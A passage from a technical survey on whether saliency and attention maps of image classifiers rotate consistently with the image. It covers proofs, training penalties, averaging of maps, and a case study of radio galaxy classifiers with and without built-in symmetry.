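If turning the baseline leaves it unchanged ($P\bar x=\bar x$), the line from it to the turned image is a turned copy of the original line, so every gradient along the line turns too. The pixel-by-pixel product then turns as well, because $P$ only moves pixels. A black baseline meets this condition, but one that is light at the top and dark at the bottom doesn't. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves a similar result for a related method, where the baseline need not be symmetric but must turn with the image.

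### The proof for removing pixels

A perturbation method can define the importance of pixel $i$ as

$$e_i(x)=f(x)-f(r_i(x))$$

where $r_i$ replaces that pixel with the one at the same position in a baseline image. Suppose $P$ moves pixel $j$ to position $i$. If the baseline is unchanged by $P$, then removing pixel $i$ from the turned image gives the same result as removing pixel $j$ first and turning the image afterwards:

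$$r_i(Px)=P\,r_j(x)$$

Invariance makes the outputs for $P\,r_j(x)$ and $r_j(x)$ equal, so $e_i(Px)=e_j(x)$. This is the argument about the robin's head, applied to one pixel.

Neither proof covers a 45-degree turn on a pixel grid. Such a turn requires interpolation, which mixes neighbouring values, so $P$ is no longer a permutation and its transpose is no longer its inverse. For a network with $D_8$ symmetry, the guarantee holds only for the $D_4$ subgroup.

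### Tests on invariant networks

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested saliency methods on several kinds of data, each with a network designed for the relevant symmetry.

| Data | Transformations | Invariance of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | Shifts in time | Exact |
| Molecules | Reordering the atoms | Exact |
| 3D objects, each made of 1,000 points | Reordering the points | Exact |
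| Film reviews | Reordering the words | Exact |
| Pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) | Shifts of the image | Exact |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100 and STL-10) | $D_4$ | Approximate |

The tests covered integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, DeepLift (a form of relevance propagation that uses a baseline) and three methods that replace, shuffle or cover parts of the input. Gradient SHAP and the shuffling method repeatedly failed on the exactly invariant networks. The others scored about 1 on the molecules and the 3D objects. In five examples like the T-shirt described earlier, the similarity between Gradient SHAP's two maps was between 0.06 and 0.21.

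Both methods fail because they use random baselines, which generally change under the transformation. These failures are less specific to symmetry than they look, because a method that draws a new random baseline each time can give two different maps for the same image. Running it twice without a transformation would show how much of the mismatch is noise. An explanation that fails for this reason is unreliable even when the image isn't rotated.

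### Networks that are almost invariant

Only the part of the experiment with photographs involved rotations, and the results there were worse. The two networks, taken from Weiler and Cesa's work on steerable filters, build in $D_8$ at first, then $D_4$, and finally only $D_1$, a single reflection. The architecture therefore encourages invariance to quarter turns but doesn't enforce it. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested 500 images from each dataset, and only under $D_4$, to avoid the artefacts of 45-degree turns.

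During training, the predictions stayed almost invariant while the gradients lost their equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar also applied the STL-10 networks to CINIC-10, which includes ImageNet photographs of similar objects. The equivariance scores were 0.87 for integrated gradients, 0.85 for DeepLift and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP, similar to the results on STL-10. One of the eight transformations in $D_4$ is the identity, which always gives a similarity of 1, so a score of 0.87 means the other seven average about 0.85.

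Predictions can agree closely even when their gradients differ, because a gradient measures slope. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. Crabbé and van der Schaar also measured invariance by the cosine similarity between two lists of class probabilities, which can barely register some differences. For (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) the similarity is 0.9998, even though the probability of the second class has tripled.

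Methods that remove whole regions should be less sensitive to rotation. Suppose that rotating an image, with or without a region removed, changes the output by at most $\varepsilon$. A region's importance is the difference between the outputs with and without it, so rotation changes the importance by at most $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a region with importance 0.30 in one orientation has importance between 0.28 and 0.32 in another. For a single pixel with importance 0.001, the possible change of 0.02 is 20 times its importance. Crabbé and van der Schaar didn't run these methods on the photographs because removing every pixel in turn would have taken too long.

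They treat the falling scores as a failure of the saliency methods, and expect a faithful explanation of an almost invariant model to keep a high score. This is reasonable for a map that is supposed to show which regions matter, but it goes too far as a criticism of the gradient itself. The gradient correctly measures how the output responds to tiny changes, and in these networks that response did depend on orientation. It would be a mistake to read a gradient map as a stable account of which parts of the photograph the network needed.

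Crabbé and van der Schaar trained convolutional networks on randomly shifted copies of heartbeat recordings and clothing images. The networks had no built-in shift symmetry, since their final stage treats different positions differently. Their predictions also became almost invariant to shifts, but their saliency maps still lost much of their consistency. Checking that a classifier's predictions stay the same under a transformation is therefore not enough to show that its maps are consistent.

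### Why attention maps have no such guarantee

These tests covered saliency maps, not attention maps. The proofs don't cover attention maps either, since they use only the function $f$ from images to outputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls the underlying property implementation invariance. An explanation method has this property if two networks that produce the same output for every input always receive the same explanation. Gradients have it, but attention maps don't, because they depend on how the network computes its output.

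A small example shows how an invariant classifier can have a map that doesn't turn. Divide an image into four patches and let $h$ be the average brightness of a patch. The classifier bases its label on the mean of the four values of $h$, so rotating the image changes nothing. A transformer could compute this mean with attention weights of 0.4 for each top patch and 0.1 for each bottom patch, if it also used its position vectors to scale the values:

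| Patches | Attention weight | Value | Contribution of each patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 0.4 | $0.625h$ | $0.25h$ |
| Bottom two | 0.1 | $2.5h$ | $0.25h$ |

The map is always bright at the top, whatever the image shows there. A trained network is unlikely to compensate this neatly, but an invariant output doesn't rule it out. In this case, the failed consistency check reveals a real fault in the map, which makes the top patches look four times as important as the bottom ones even though all four contribute in the same way.

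An attention map that doesn't turn with the image can still be a correct record of the weights, since a network may go through different internal steps in different orientations before arriving at the same output. Such a record helps an engineer who wants to know what one layer did, but not a user who takes the bright regions to be the ones the answer depended on. The same distinction arises when developers make an ordinary network invariant by averaging its predictions over four rotated copies of an image, because the attention map from the upright copy describes only one of the four runs.

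Another of Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments is more relevant to attention maps. It tests methods that explain a prediction by pointing to similar training images. These explanations should stay the same when the input image is rotated. One such method measures similarity using features from inside the network. With the same CINIC-10 classifier, its invariance score was 0.64 using features from an early layer, which rotate with the image, and 0.98 using features from a late layer designed to be invariant. An explanation taken from inside a network is only as consistent as the layer it comes from, so an attention map needs its own guarantee, such as the proof for the equivariant gate.

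### Maps that turn perfectly and explain nothing

Like the brightness map described earlier, a fixed ring $R$ around the centre of the image passes the consistency test without explaining the decision. The ring is the same for every image and every network, and a quarter turn or flip leaves it unchanged, so

$$A(g\cdot x)=R=g\cdot R=g\cdot A(x)$$

and the equivariance score is exactly 1.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, used a fixed map highlighting the centre of the frame as a control in a study of video classifiers. The table compares it with a random map and two saliency methods on short clips of people handling objects. The pointing score is the share of frames in which the map's brightest point falls inside a box around a hand or object. The perturbation score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, with patches ranked within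 each frame. The last column gives the correlation between a method's maps before and after the researchers replace the network's parameters with random ones.

| Map | Pointing | Perturbation | Correlation after randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | −0.03 | 1.00 |
| Fixed centre | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The fixed map located objects better than Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, because objects tend to be near the middle of the frame. It also beat the random map in the perturbation test, on this and two other video collections. But it scored well below both saliency methods in that test, so the test distinguished them from a map that ignores the network. A consistency test could not have distinguished them, because a round central map would have scored 1.

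Randomising a network's parameters immediately exposes a map that doesn't depend on them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* after noticing that the output of an edge detector, which involves no classifier, can look strikingly like a saliency map. If the edge detector treats all directions alike, its output also rotates with the image. In their experiments, gradients and Grad-CAM changed when they randomised the parameters, but Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, hardly changed. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the labels were no longer related to its shape.

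If every layer of a network is equivariant, Guided Backprop's map will rotate with the image, because each backward step works the same way in all orientations. Guided Backprop would then get the highest score on a consistency test, even though its maps barely depend on what the network learned.

Nor is it enough that a map changes with the network's parameters. Consider an equivariant gate that multiplies the features at each location by a positive weight, followed by a layer that scales every feature vector to length 1:

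$$\frac{\alpha_i x_i}{\|\alpha_i x_i\|}=\frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|}$$

With features (3, 4), a weight of 0.1 gives (0.3, 0.4) and a weight of 0.9 gives (2.7, 3.6). After scaling to length 1, both become (0.6, 0.8). The map turns with the image and depends on the gate's learned parameters, yet it has no effect on the label. Real networks contain similar steps. Trędowicz and colleagues point out that a final normalisation in the video classifiers removes the length of the feature vector, so changing only that length leaves the class scores unchanged.

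When an image is symmetric, a shortened explanation can be arbitrary even if the full map is perfectly consistent. If a picture of a butterfly is its own mirror image, then $g\cdot x=x$, and an equivariant map must satisfy $A(x)=g\cdot A(x)$, so both wings get the same weights. This is correct for a classifier that is invariant under reflection, since covering either wing has the same effect. But a list of the five most important patches may have to include a patch from one wing and leave out the equally important matching patch from the other. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes this problem for networks that process graphs, where equivariance forces ties between interchangeable parts.

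### When orientation is part of the answer

An invariant classifier would be wrong for some tasks. In many typefaces, a 6 turned upside down is a 9. A classifier invariant to half turns must give both the same output, so it cannot distinguish them. An ordinary classifier can tell them apart, and its attention map need not rotate with the digit. For example, it might recognise a 6 by the loop at the bottom and a 9 by the tail at the bottom.

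Reflections cause a similar problem in chest X-rays. The heart normally lies towards the left of the chest, but in people with dextrocardia it lies towards the right. Mirroring a normal X-ray can make it look like dextrocardia, so a classifier invariant under reflection could not recognise the condition. If a radiologist flips an image and an ordinary classifier's map moves from the lungs to the heart, the map may be correct, because the heart's position is now evidence of an abnormality. The same shift would be suspicious in a classifier that detects broken ribs, because the side usually makes no difference to whether there is a fracture.

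Sometimes the output should change in a predictable way. *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* (2016) gives the example of cars in aerial images. Turning the image should not affect whether a network detects a car, but it should change the direction the network predicts the car is facing. *Equivariant neural networks and equivarification* (2019) describes a network that predicts both a handwritten digit and its angle. The consistency argument still works for such networks if one compares corresponding answers. Write $c$ for an answer such as "7, upright" and $g\cdot c$ for "7, turned by 90 degrees". If

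$$f_{g\cdot c}(g\cdot x)=f_c(x)$$

for every image, the chain rule again gives a gradient that turns. A developer should therefore compare the map for "7, upright" on the original with the map for "7, turned by 90 degrees" on the turned image. Using "7, upright" for both would compare evidence for a right answer with evidence for a wrong one.

An attention map can also rotate exactly with the image while the label changes. Suppose an equivariant gate highlights the loop of a 6, and an ordinary final layer then uses the loop's position to choose the label. After a half turn, the gate highlights the same loop, but the label is now 9. The map is consistent and the loop matters, but the map doesn't explain why the labels differ, because it highlights the same ink in both pictures and the difference depends on where the loop is in the frame.

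### The missing comparison

The most direct way to find out whether built-in symmetry makes attention maps more faithful would be to run perturbation tests on an equivariant attention network and a comparable ordinary one. No published study seems to have done this. Ông and Bökman compared the accuracy of networks matched by number of parameters, and Zaheer and colleagues measured how consistent the features were. *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (2024) compares explanations, but for networks that recognise 3D objects, and the maps it compares are not attention maps. The maps of a rotation-invariant network were more consistent across rotations than those of ordinary networks, though not perfectly consistent. This comparison did not measure how faithful the maps were.

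Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, measured both properties, but in ordinary vision transformers trained to be more consistent. In a base-sized model, the consistency of the maps under flips rose from 0.14 to 0.27 on their scale. The maps also improved on both perturbation measures, with the area under the insertion curve rising from 0.45 to 0.68 and the area under the deletion curve falling from 0.14 to 0.05. This improvement can't be credited to consistency alone, because the training also rewarded the network for keeping its prediction when only the selected regions were visible and losing it when they were missing, which is very close to what insertion and deletion measure. The preprint still contains editing notes, so the figures may change.

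Part of the result of a matched experiment is predictable. If a classifier is exactly invariant and its map is exactly equivariant, removing the brightest regions from a rotated image gives a rotated copy of the original image with the same regions removed. The classifier's output is the same at every step, so the two deletion curves are identical, assuming no ties and a fill that looks the same in every orientation. Built-in symmetry therefore makes the perturbation score equal in all orientations, but that score can still be poor. An ordinary network may score well on upright images and poorly on rotated ones, so a fair experiment would have to test both networks on both kinds of image, with a random ranking for each network as a baseline.

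## Consistency through training instead of architecture

Developers can train a standard architecture to produce attention maps that turn with the image, either by using rotated images or by adding a penalty for maps that fail to turn. Neither method guarantees a consistent map. Averaging a trained network's maps over several rotated copies of the image does, and it leaves the network unchanged.

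### Training on rotated copies

Data augmentation is the simplest method. The developer adds transformed copies of the training images and keeps their labels. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a transformation $g$, training then reduces

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+L\big(f(g\cdot x),y\big)$$

where $L$ measures the error of the prediction. The map appears nowhere in this sum, so training affects it only through the label.

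This constrains the map only loosely. Many convolutional classifiers compute a class score by averaging a grid of evidence for that class. If the grid for "cat" has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), the score is 1. When the image flips from left to right, the rows should become (0, 4) and (0, 0). But the score is still 1 if the grid doesn't move, or if it has a 1 in every position, so the training objective has the same value for all three grids.

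In *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained a 50-layer network on photographs of people and their mirror images, but its attention maps for "face mask" and "jeans" still highlighted different areas after a flip. Pang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond CNNs*, call data augmentation a soft constraint because it doesn't guarantee symmetry even on the training images.

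*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much rotation equivariance a network can learn from augmentation. It compares an ordinary Mamba network with one that has built-in $C_4$ symmetry, on a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. Mamba networks read an image's patches one after another along fixed paths and carry a running state from patch to patch. They have no attention weights, so the results concern the networks' outputs and not attention maps. The equivariance error is the squared difference between the output for a rotated image and the rotated output for the original, relative to the size of the output.

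| Network | Rotations in training | Equivariance error | Accuracy, upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.450 | 87.96% | 76.44% | 74.86% | 76.84% |
| Ordinary | Up to 30° | 0.440 | 87.80% | 77.82% | 75.72% | 76.96% |
| Ordinary | Up to 120° | 0.158 | 86.52% | 84.20% | 79.12% | 83.28% |
| Ordinary | Up to 180° | 0.179 | 86.50% | 85.34% | 85.18% | 85.00% |
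| Built-in $C_4$ | Up to 180° | 0.0003 | 88.48% | 88.48% | 88.48% | 88.48% |

Full augmentation made the ordinary network's labels much more stable. Rotating the images lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points without full augmentation, but by at most 1.5 points with it. However, full augmentation also lowered accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%.

The equivariance error improved less. After full augmentation it was 0.179, about the same as the 0.172 that Zhao and colleagues measured in the network before any training. Widening the rotation range from 120 to 180 degrees raised the error slightly, although accuracy on upside-down images rose by six points. Predicted labels can evidently become more stable without the rest of the computation becoming more stable too, as in the almost invariant networks whose gradients were inconsistent.

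Pang and colleagues suggest that accuracy is lost because an ordinary network has to learn separate filters for the same pattern in different orientations. They estimate that building in the symmetry removes roughly two thirds of this redundancy. The equivariant Mamba network had 10 million parameters, compared with 30 million for the ordinary one.

### Penalising maps that don't turn

The training objective can also include the map itself. Most studies that do this use class activation maps, which are saliency maps in the sense used here, even when their titles say "attention". A class activation map shows the grid of evidence from the "cat" example. At position $p$, its value for class $c$ is

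$$M_c(p)=\sum_k w_{ck}F_k(p)$$

where $F_k$ is the $k$-th feature channel of the last convolutional layer and $w_{ck}$ is the final layer's weight for that channel and class. In the networks Guo and colleagues used, the average of this map is the class score, apart from a constant. Attention weights have no such direct link to the score.

Guo and colleagues passed each image and a transformed copy through the same network and added a penalty for the difference between the maps:

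$$\ell=\ell_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{NLHW}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big\|g\cdot M_j(x_i)-M_j(g\cdot x_i)\big\|_2$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $L$ the number of labels, and $H$ and $W$ the height and width of the map. The factor $\lambda$, which they set to 1, controls the weight of the penalty. If a two-pixel map is (3, 1) and stays (3, 1) after the image is flipped, when it should become (1, 3), the norm of the difference is 2.83. The second copy is needed only during training, so the finished network is as fast as before.

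They tested the method on photographs of people with 14 possible labels, such as "sunglasses" and "long hair". The table gives mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks the images for each label. The same network without augmentation or a penalty scored 83.4%.

| Transformation | As augmentation only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 32 pixels | 83.7% | 83.9% |
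| Rotation by 90° | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Smaller scale | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Left-right flip | 84.2% | 86.3% |

The penalty improved the results for every transformation, but only slightly for shifts, which convolutional networks already handle well. For flips, it worked better than requiring both copies to have the same features (85.1%) or the same labels (85.4%).

Training with penalties for both flips and scaling reduced the measured inconsistency from 93.23 to 2.85 for flips and from 64.34 to 0.74 for scaling. These figures exaggerate the advantage over augmentation, because the comparison network was trained without augmentation. The measure also isn't adjusted for the size of the map's values, so weaker contrast alone would lower it. In one illustrated example, a network trained only with the scaling penalty still produced inconsistent maps under flips, so a developer can't expect the benefit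 to extend to transformations left out of training.

A map with the same value everywhere is unhelpful, but it also satisfies the penalty because it turns perfectly with the image, and it can still give the right class score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a similar problem in *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, where they trained a network to outline objects using only image labels. The network refined each class activation map by averaging over pixels with similar features. When they penalised differences between the refined maps of two copies of an image, the network soon assigned every pixel to the same class. They avoided this by comparing the refined map of one copy with the unrefined map of the other.

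Wang and colleagues measured how much the regions derived from the maps overlapped with human outlines. The basic penalty raised the overlap from 47.43% to 49.90%, and adding the refinement step raised it to 55.08%. Most of the gain therefore came with the refinement, which uses attention-like weights between pixels, although the penalty still compares class activation maps. A further change to the training raised the overlap to 55.41%. These results used only changes of scale, and adding rotations of up to 20 degrees lowered the overlap to 53.13%. Wang and colleagues suggest that maps of rotated copies were already too similar for the network to learn much from them. That may explain why rotations didn't improve the overlap, but not why they reduced it.

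Rotation was more useful in medical scans. In *Weakly supervised segmentation with cross-modality equivariant constraints*, Patel and Dolz (2021) outlined brain tumours in several types of MRI scan, again using only whole-image labels. Rotation by quarter turns improved the results for every scan type, while flips, shifts and scaling improved some and worsened others.

They also compared maps between scan types, since different scans of the same slice show the same tumour. The table gives Dice scores, which are twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. All three versions also trained the networks for different scan types to agree on the label.

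| Scan types | No penalty on maps | Transformation penalty | Also comparing maps between scan types |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 | 55.9 | 55.1 | 59.7 |
| T1 and FLAIR | 50.1 | 52.9 | 58.9 |
| T1c and FLAIR | 51.4 | 55.5 | 57.6 |
| All four | 46.4 | 54.4 | 56.8 |

The transformation penalty helped in three of these four cases. The comparison between scan types helped in all four, but it gives the network information that symmetry alone doesn't provide. The scores varied a lot between patients, with standard deviations of about 11 to 16 points.

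Patel and Dolz found that a large penalty early in training made the maps worse. One likely reason is that consistency is of little use until the network has learned to find evidence for the labels. To avoid the problem, they multiplied the penalty by $e^{-(t-15)^2}$ until epoch 15, where $t$ counts passes through the training data. This factor is 0.02 at epoch 13, 0.37 at epoch 14 and 1 from epoch 15 onwards, so for most of the early epochs the network learned from the labels alone.

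For ordinary classification, the gains can be small. *Saliency Map Based Data Augmentation* (Al-afandi, Magyar and Horváth, 2022) applied a similar penalty to gradient maps. With rotations of up to 10 degrees, average accuracy over five training runs rose from 74.5% to 75.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.6% to 91.9% on photographs of house numbers. With vertical flips, it rose by 2.7 points on house numbers but fell by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10. *Hybrid Domain Consistency Constraints-Based Deep Neural Network for Facial Expression Recognition* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied a flip penalty to class activation maps and reports gains of 0.3 to 3.84 points over earlier methods. It also used a second penalty on the feature channels, so these gains don't isolate the effect of consistent maps.

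Al-afandi and colleagues argue that penalising differences between attention maps is more flexible than requiring identical outputs. In their view, a network's confidence may reasonably fall when a car is upside down, but its map should still highlight the car. This approach is sensible when the same object is the evidence in every orientation, but it would be wrong for a network that detects dextrocardia, because flipping the image changes the correct diagnosis.

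These five studies measured accuracy or overlap with human outlines, but none tested whether the maps became more faithful. Applying the penalty to the weights of an attention gate adds another risk, because a gate with softmax weights could satisfy the penalty by giving every location the same weight. If the network also has an ungated route to the classifier, this might barely reduce classification accuracy. Developers who use such a penalty should therefore check the maps with a perturbation test as well as a consistency score.

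### Averaging the maps afterwards

Averaging requires no training. For each transformation in a group $G$, the developer transforms the image, computes the map and undoes the transformation on the map. The average of the results is

$$\bar A(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}\cdot A(g\cdot x)$$

To see why this map turns with the image, apply the formula to a transformed image $h\cdot x$ and write $k=gh$, so that $g^{-1}=hk^{-1}$:

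$$\begin{aligned}\bar A(h\cdot x)&=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}\cdot A(gh\cdot x)\\&=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k\in G}hk^{-1}\cdot A(k\cdot x)=h\cdot\bar A(x)\end{aligned}$$

As $g$ runs through the group, $k$ also takes every value in the group exactly once, so the second sum contains the same terms in a different order. This proof works for any network.

It assumes that the transformations form a group and move pixels exactly, as quarter turns and flips of a square image do. *Playing the network backward* (2026) averages saliency maps over 50 random combinations of small shifts, flips and rotations of up to 10 degrees. These do not form a group, because two 10-degree turns make a 20-degree turn, which is outside that range, so the paper describes the result as smoothing and does not claim that it is exact. *DAVE* also averages only over small transformations of the original image.

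Averaging can sometimes correct a misleading map. For the invariant classifier whose map was always brighter at the top, averaging the weights of 0.4 and 0.1 over quarter turns gives each patch 0.25, which matches the patches' equal contributions.

Averaging can hide a classifier's dependence on orientation. Suppose a network recognises an upright robin by its head, and its map gives the head a weight of 0.7 and the branch under the bird 0.1. In the other three orientations it relies on the branch, and the weights are reversed. The averaged map gives the head 0.25 and the branch 0.55. A user who sees this map next to the prediction for the upright photograph would wrongly conclude that the network relied mainly on the branch, and a consistency test would not reveal the error.

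Jiao and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that adjust an explanation but not the classifier. Such methods can make the explanations more consistent, but the classifier still relies on different evidence in different orientations. Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose combining explanations over symmetries, but for explanations that should stay the same when the image is transformed, such as lists of similar training images. Their classifiers are already invariant, so there is less orientation dependence for the combined explanation to hide.

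The averaged map is easier to defend if the developer averages the prediction over the same copies. For gradients the two match exactly. If $\bar f(x)$ is the average of $f(g\cdot x)$ over the group, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}\cdot\nabla f(g\cdot x)$$

for quarter turns and flips, so the averaged gradient map is the gradient of the averaged classifier. Attention maps have no such identity, but the average at least summarises the runs that produced the answer. Showing how much the individual maps differ, for example as a second grid of standard deviations, would warn users when the average conceals a disagreement.

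Averaging also doesn't always improve a map's accuracy. Wang and colleagues combined maps from four image sizes. For the ordinary network, the overlap was 47.43%, no better than the 47.51% from its best single size. For the network trained with the penalty, the overlap rose from 52.25% to 55.41%. Combining maps may help more when they already roughly agree on where the object is.

### When to build the symmetry in

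| Method | Does the map turn with the image? | Extra cost in training | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | No guarantee | More varied images to learn | None |
| Penalty on maps | Often more closely, but no guarantee | A second copy of each image | None |
| Averaging maps | Exactly, for quarter turns and flips | None | One run per transformation |
| Built-in symmetry | Exactly, for quarter turns and flips, if the grid sizes fit | A new architecture to train | Depends on the design |

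Averaging gives the same guarantee as building the symmetry in, so the guarantee alone doesn't justify a new architecture. The advantage of an equivariant attention network is that a single run produces both the label and a consistent map of the weights the network applied in that run. An averaged map generally doesn't match the weights applied in any run.

Built-in symmetry can also make better use of computation. Zhao and colleagues trained a Mamba network that processes four rotated copies of an image and averages the outputs. They halved this network's width so that it used about as many operations as their equivariant network. The averaging network reached 84.50% accuracy, compared with 88.58% for the equivariant network and 87.80% for the ordinary one. The equivariant network still ran about 1.2 times slower than the ordinary one, despite using a similar number of operations. Replacing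 only the scanning paths with symmetric ones gave no consistent gain, so a developer has to convert the whole network.

The benefit of that effort depends largely on the images. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the typical position of each class changes when the labelled images are rotated. The sky is usually at the top of a street scene, for instance, so rotation moves it. Their measure ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 for four collections of everyday images and was at most 0.05 for four collections of aerial and medical images. When they trained networks to outline objects, a mid-sized equivariant network beat the ordinary one by 3.0 to 5.9 points on the aerial and medical images. On the everyday images, the difference ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.3. They treat the link between image layout and gains as a correlation, not as proof of cause.

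A new architecture is therefore easiest to justify for images with no natural upright direction, particularly when labelled examples are scarce and users will see a map beside every prediction. For an existing classifier of everyday photographs, it usually makes more sense to keep the network and show its map for the image as given. Averaging the map is also reasonable if the prediction is averaged too.

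## Radio galaxy classifiers with and without built-in symmetry

Images of radio galaxies have no natural upright direction, and astronomers have labelled only a small fraction of them. Researchers at the University of Manchester published an attention-gate classifier for these images in 2020 and a version with built-in symmetry in 2021. The two studies used the same data and similar networks, so they allow the most direct comparison of attention maps with and without symmetry.

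### Telling two kinds of galaxy apart

A radio galaxy has an active supermassive black hole at its centre, which drives out jets of particles. The jets emit radio waves and often spread into wide clouds called lobes. In 1974 Fanaroff and Riley sorted these galaxies by where they are brightest. Type I galaxies (FRI) are brightest near the centre and fade towards the edges. Type II galaxies (FRII) are brightest towards their outer ends. Lines, Font-Ouer Roset and Scaife (2024), in *E(2)-Equivariant Features in Machine Learning for Morphological Classification of Radio Galaxies*, give the rule as a ratio:

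$$R=\frac{\text{distance between the brightest regions on opposite sides}}{\text{total extent of the galaxy}}$$

A galaxy is FRI if $R$ is below 0.5 and FRII if $R$ is above 0.5. If a galaxy is 100 arcseconds long and its brightest regions are 30 arcseconds apart, $R$ is 0.3 and the galaxy is FRI. If they are 80 arcseconds apart, $R$ is 0.8 and the galaxy is FRII.

Rotating or mirroring the image changes neither distance, so the label stays the same. Orientation could still be a clue if galaxies in the two classes tended to point in different directions on the sky. Scaife and Porter (2021), in *Fanaroff-Riley classification of radio galaxies using group-equivariant convolutional neural networks*, reviewed the evidence for this. Some surveys found that the jets of neighbouring galaxies line up slightly within patches of sky a degree or two across, but these surveys do not show a difference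 between the classes. Scaife and Porter also had no reason to expect one mirror form to be more common than the other. They warn, however, that images from one small patch of sky might share a preferred direction.

The Manchester studies used the MiraBest image collection, described in detail in *MiraBest* (Porter and Scaife, 2023). It contains 1,256 images from the FIRST radio survey, each 150 by 150 pixels. Processing set every pixel below three times the noise level to zero, so most of each image is blank. The astronomers Miraghaei and Best labelled the galaxies by eye and marked the labels they were unsure of. The collection has 591 FRI galaxies, 631 FRII galaxies and 34 hybrids, which look like FRI on one side and FRII on the other. Almost a third of the FRI and FRII labels are uncertain, and some are probably wrong, which limits the accuracy that any classifier can reach on them.

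### A classifier that sees only gated features

Bowles and colleagues' first network has three of the attention gates described earlier, on grids of 37 by 37, 75 by 75 and 150 by 150 locations. It sums the gated features over all locations to get 54 numbers, which the final layers turn into two class scores. The network has about 101,000 parameters, compared with 250,000 for an earlier radio galaxy classifier without attention. On a smaller dataset the two performed about equally well (88% and 89%). On MiraBest the new network reached 84%, or 92% when the researchers trained and tested it only on confident labels.

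This design rules out the ungated route that makes the ultrasound network's map hard to interpret. It also has a useful property that follows from its final layers, all of which are linear. The score for class $c$ is

$$s_c=b_c+\sum_{n=1}^{3}\sum_{p}\alpha^{(n)}_p\left(u^{(n)}_c\cdot x^{(n)}_p\right)$$

where $\alpha^{(n)}_p$ is the weight of gate $n$ at location $p$, $x^{(n)}_p$ is the feature vector there, and the constants $b_c$ and $u^{(n)}_c$ come from the trained final layers. Each location therefore adds an exact amount to each score. As in the simplified network discussed earlier, the attention map shows only the first factor, $\alpha$, so it can't show whether a location raises or lowers the score.

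A developer could plot the whole product to account exactly for the last step, separately for FRI and FRII, without gradients or masking. Neither Manchester study shows such a plot. Both show the weights instead, usually averaged over the three gates, although the network never uses that average. Range normalisation stretches each gate's map to a maximum of 1, so the peak of the average mostly indicates how closely the gates' brightest points coincide. The peak was 0.98 for an example FRI galaxy and 0.74 for an example FRII galaxy, so the brightest points were closer together in the FRI case.

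### Choosing a network for its maps

Bowles and colleagues compared four ways of normalising the gate's scores, three of which appeared earlier. The fourth, standardisation, subtracts 0.5 from each score and divides by 0.25, so its weights can be negative. The second column of the table uses the final layers of the main network, and the third averages over four designs for those layers.

| Normalisation | Accuracy, main design | Accuracy, average of four designs | What the maps highlight |
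|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87% | 86% | Very few locations |
| Sigmoid | 87% | 84% | Regions that observers can't recognise |
| Range | 84% | 82% | The area around the galaxy |
| Standardisation | 66% | 70% | On average, the centre or blank sky |

The researchers chose range normalisation for their main network because its maps were clearer, and kept the third gate because it made the maps less spread out. In their comparison, networks with range normalisation reached 87% accuracy with two gates and 85% with three. These choices reduced accuracy little, if at all, since a difference of three percentage points on their 153 test images is fewer than five galaxies.

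The choice matters more for their other conclusion, that the highlighted regions align well with those an expert would look at. They had trained 16 combinations of normalisation and final layers, and they preferred the one whose maps were easiest to relate to astronomers' methods. If each combination independently had a 10% chance of producing convincing maps by accident, the probability that at least one would do so would be $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%. The real chances are unknown and surely not independent, but because the resemblance helped them select the network, it is weak evidence that the network classifies galaxies the way an astronomer does. The softmax and sigmoid networks classified the galaxies at least as well, although their maps did not look like an astronomer's choice of regions.

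The chosen map still shows the weights that its network applied, and the less readable maps aren't necessarily worse explanations. The sigmoid networks tended to give high weights to blank sky around the galaxy. This could be useful, because the ratio $R$ depends on the galaxy's total extent and the blank area shows where the galaxy ends. Biases and normalisation inside a network can give blank sky nonzero features, so a network could in principle measure extent by adding them up. Nobody has tested whether the sigmoid networks do this.

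The gates also seem unnecessary for the task. A version that replaced them with pooling and a single final layer reached 86%. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded text datasets from their tests when attention was similarly unnecessary. The gated network may still depend on its gates, but its accuracy is not evidence that they found the right regions.

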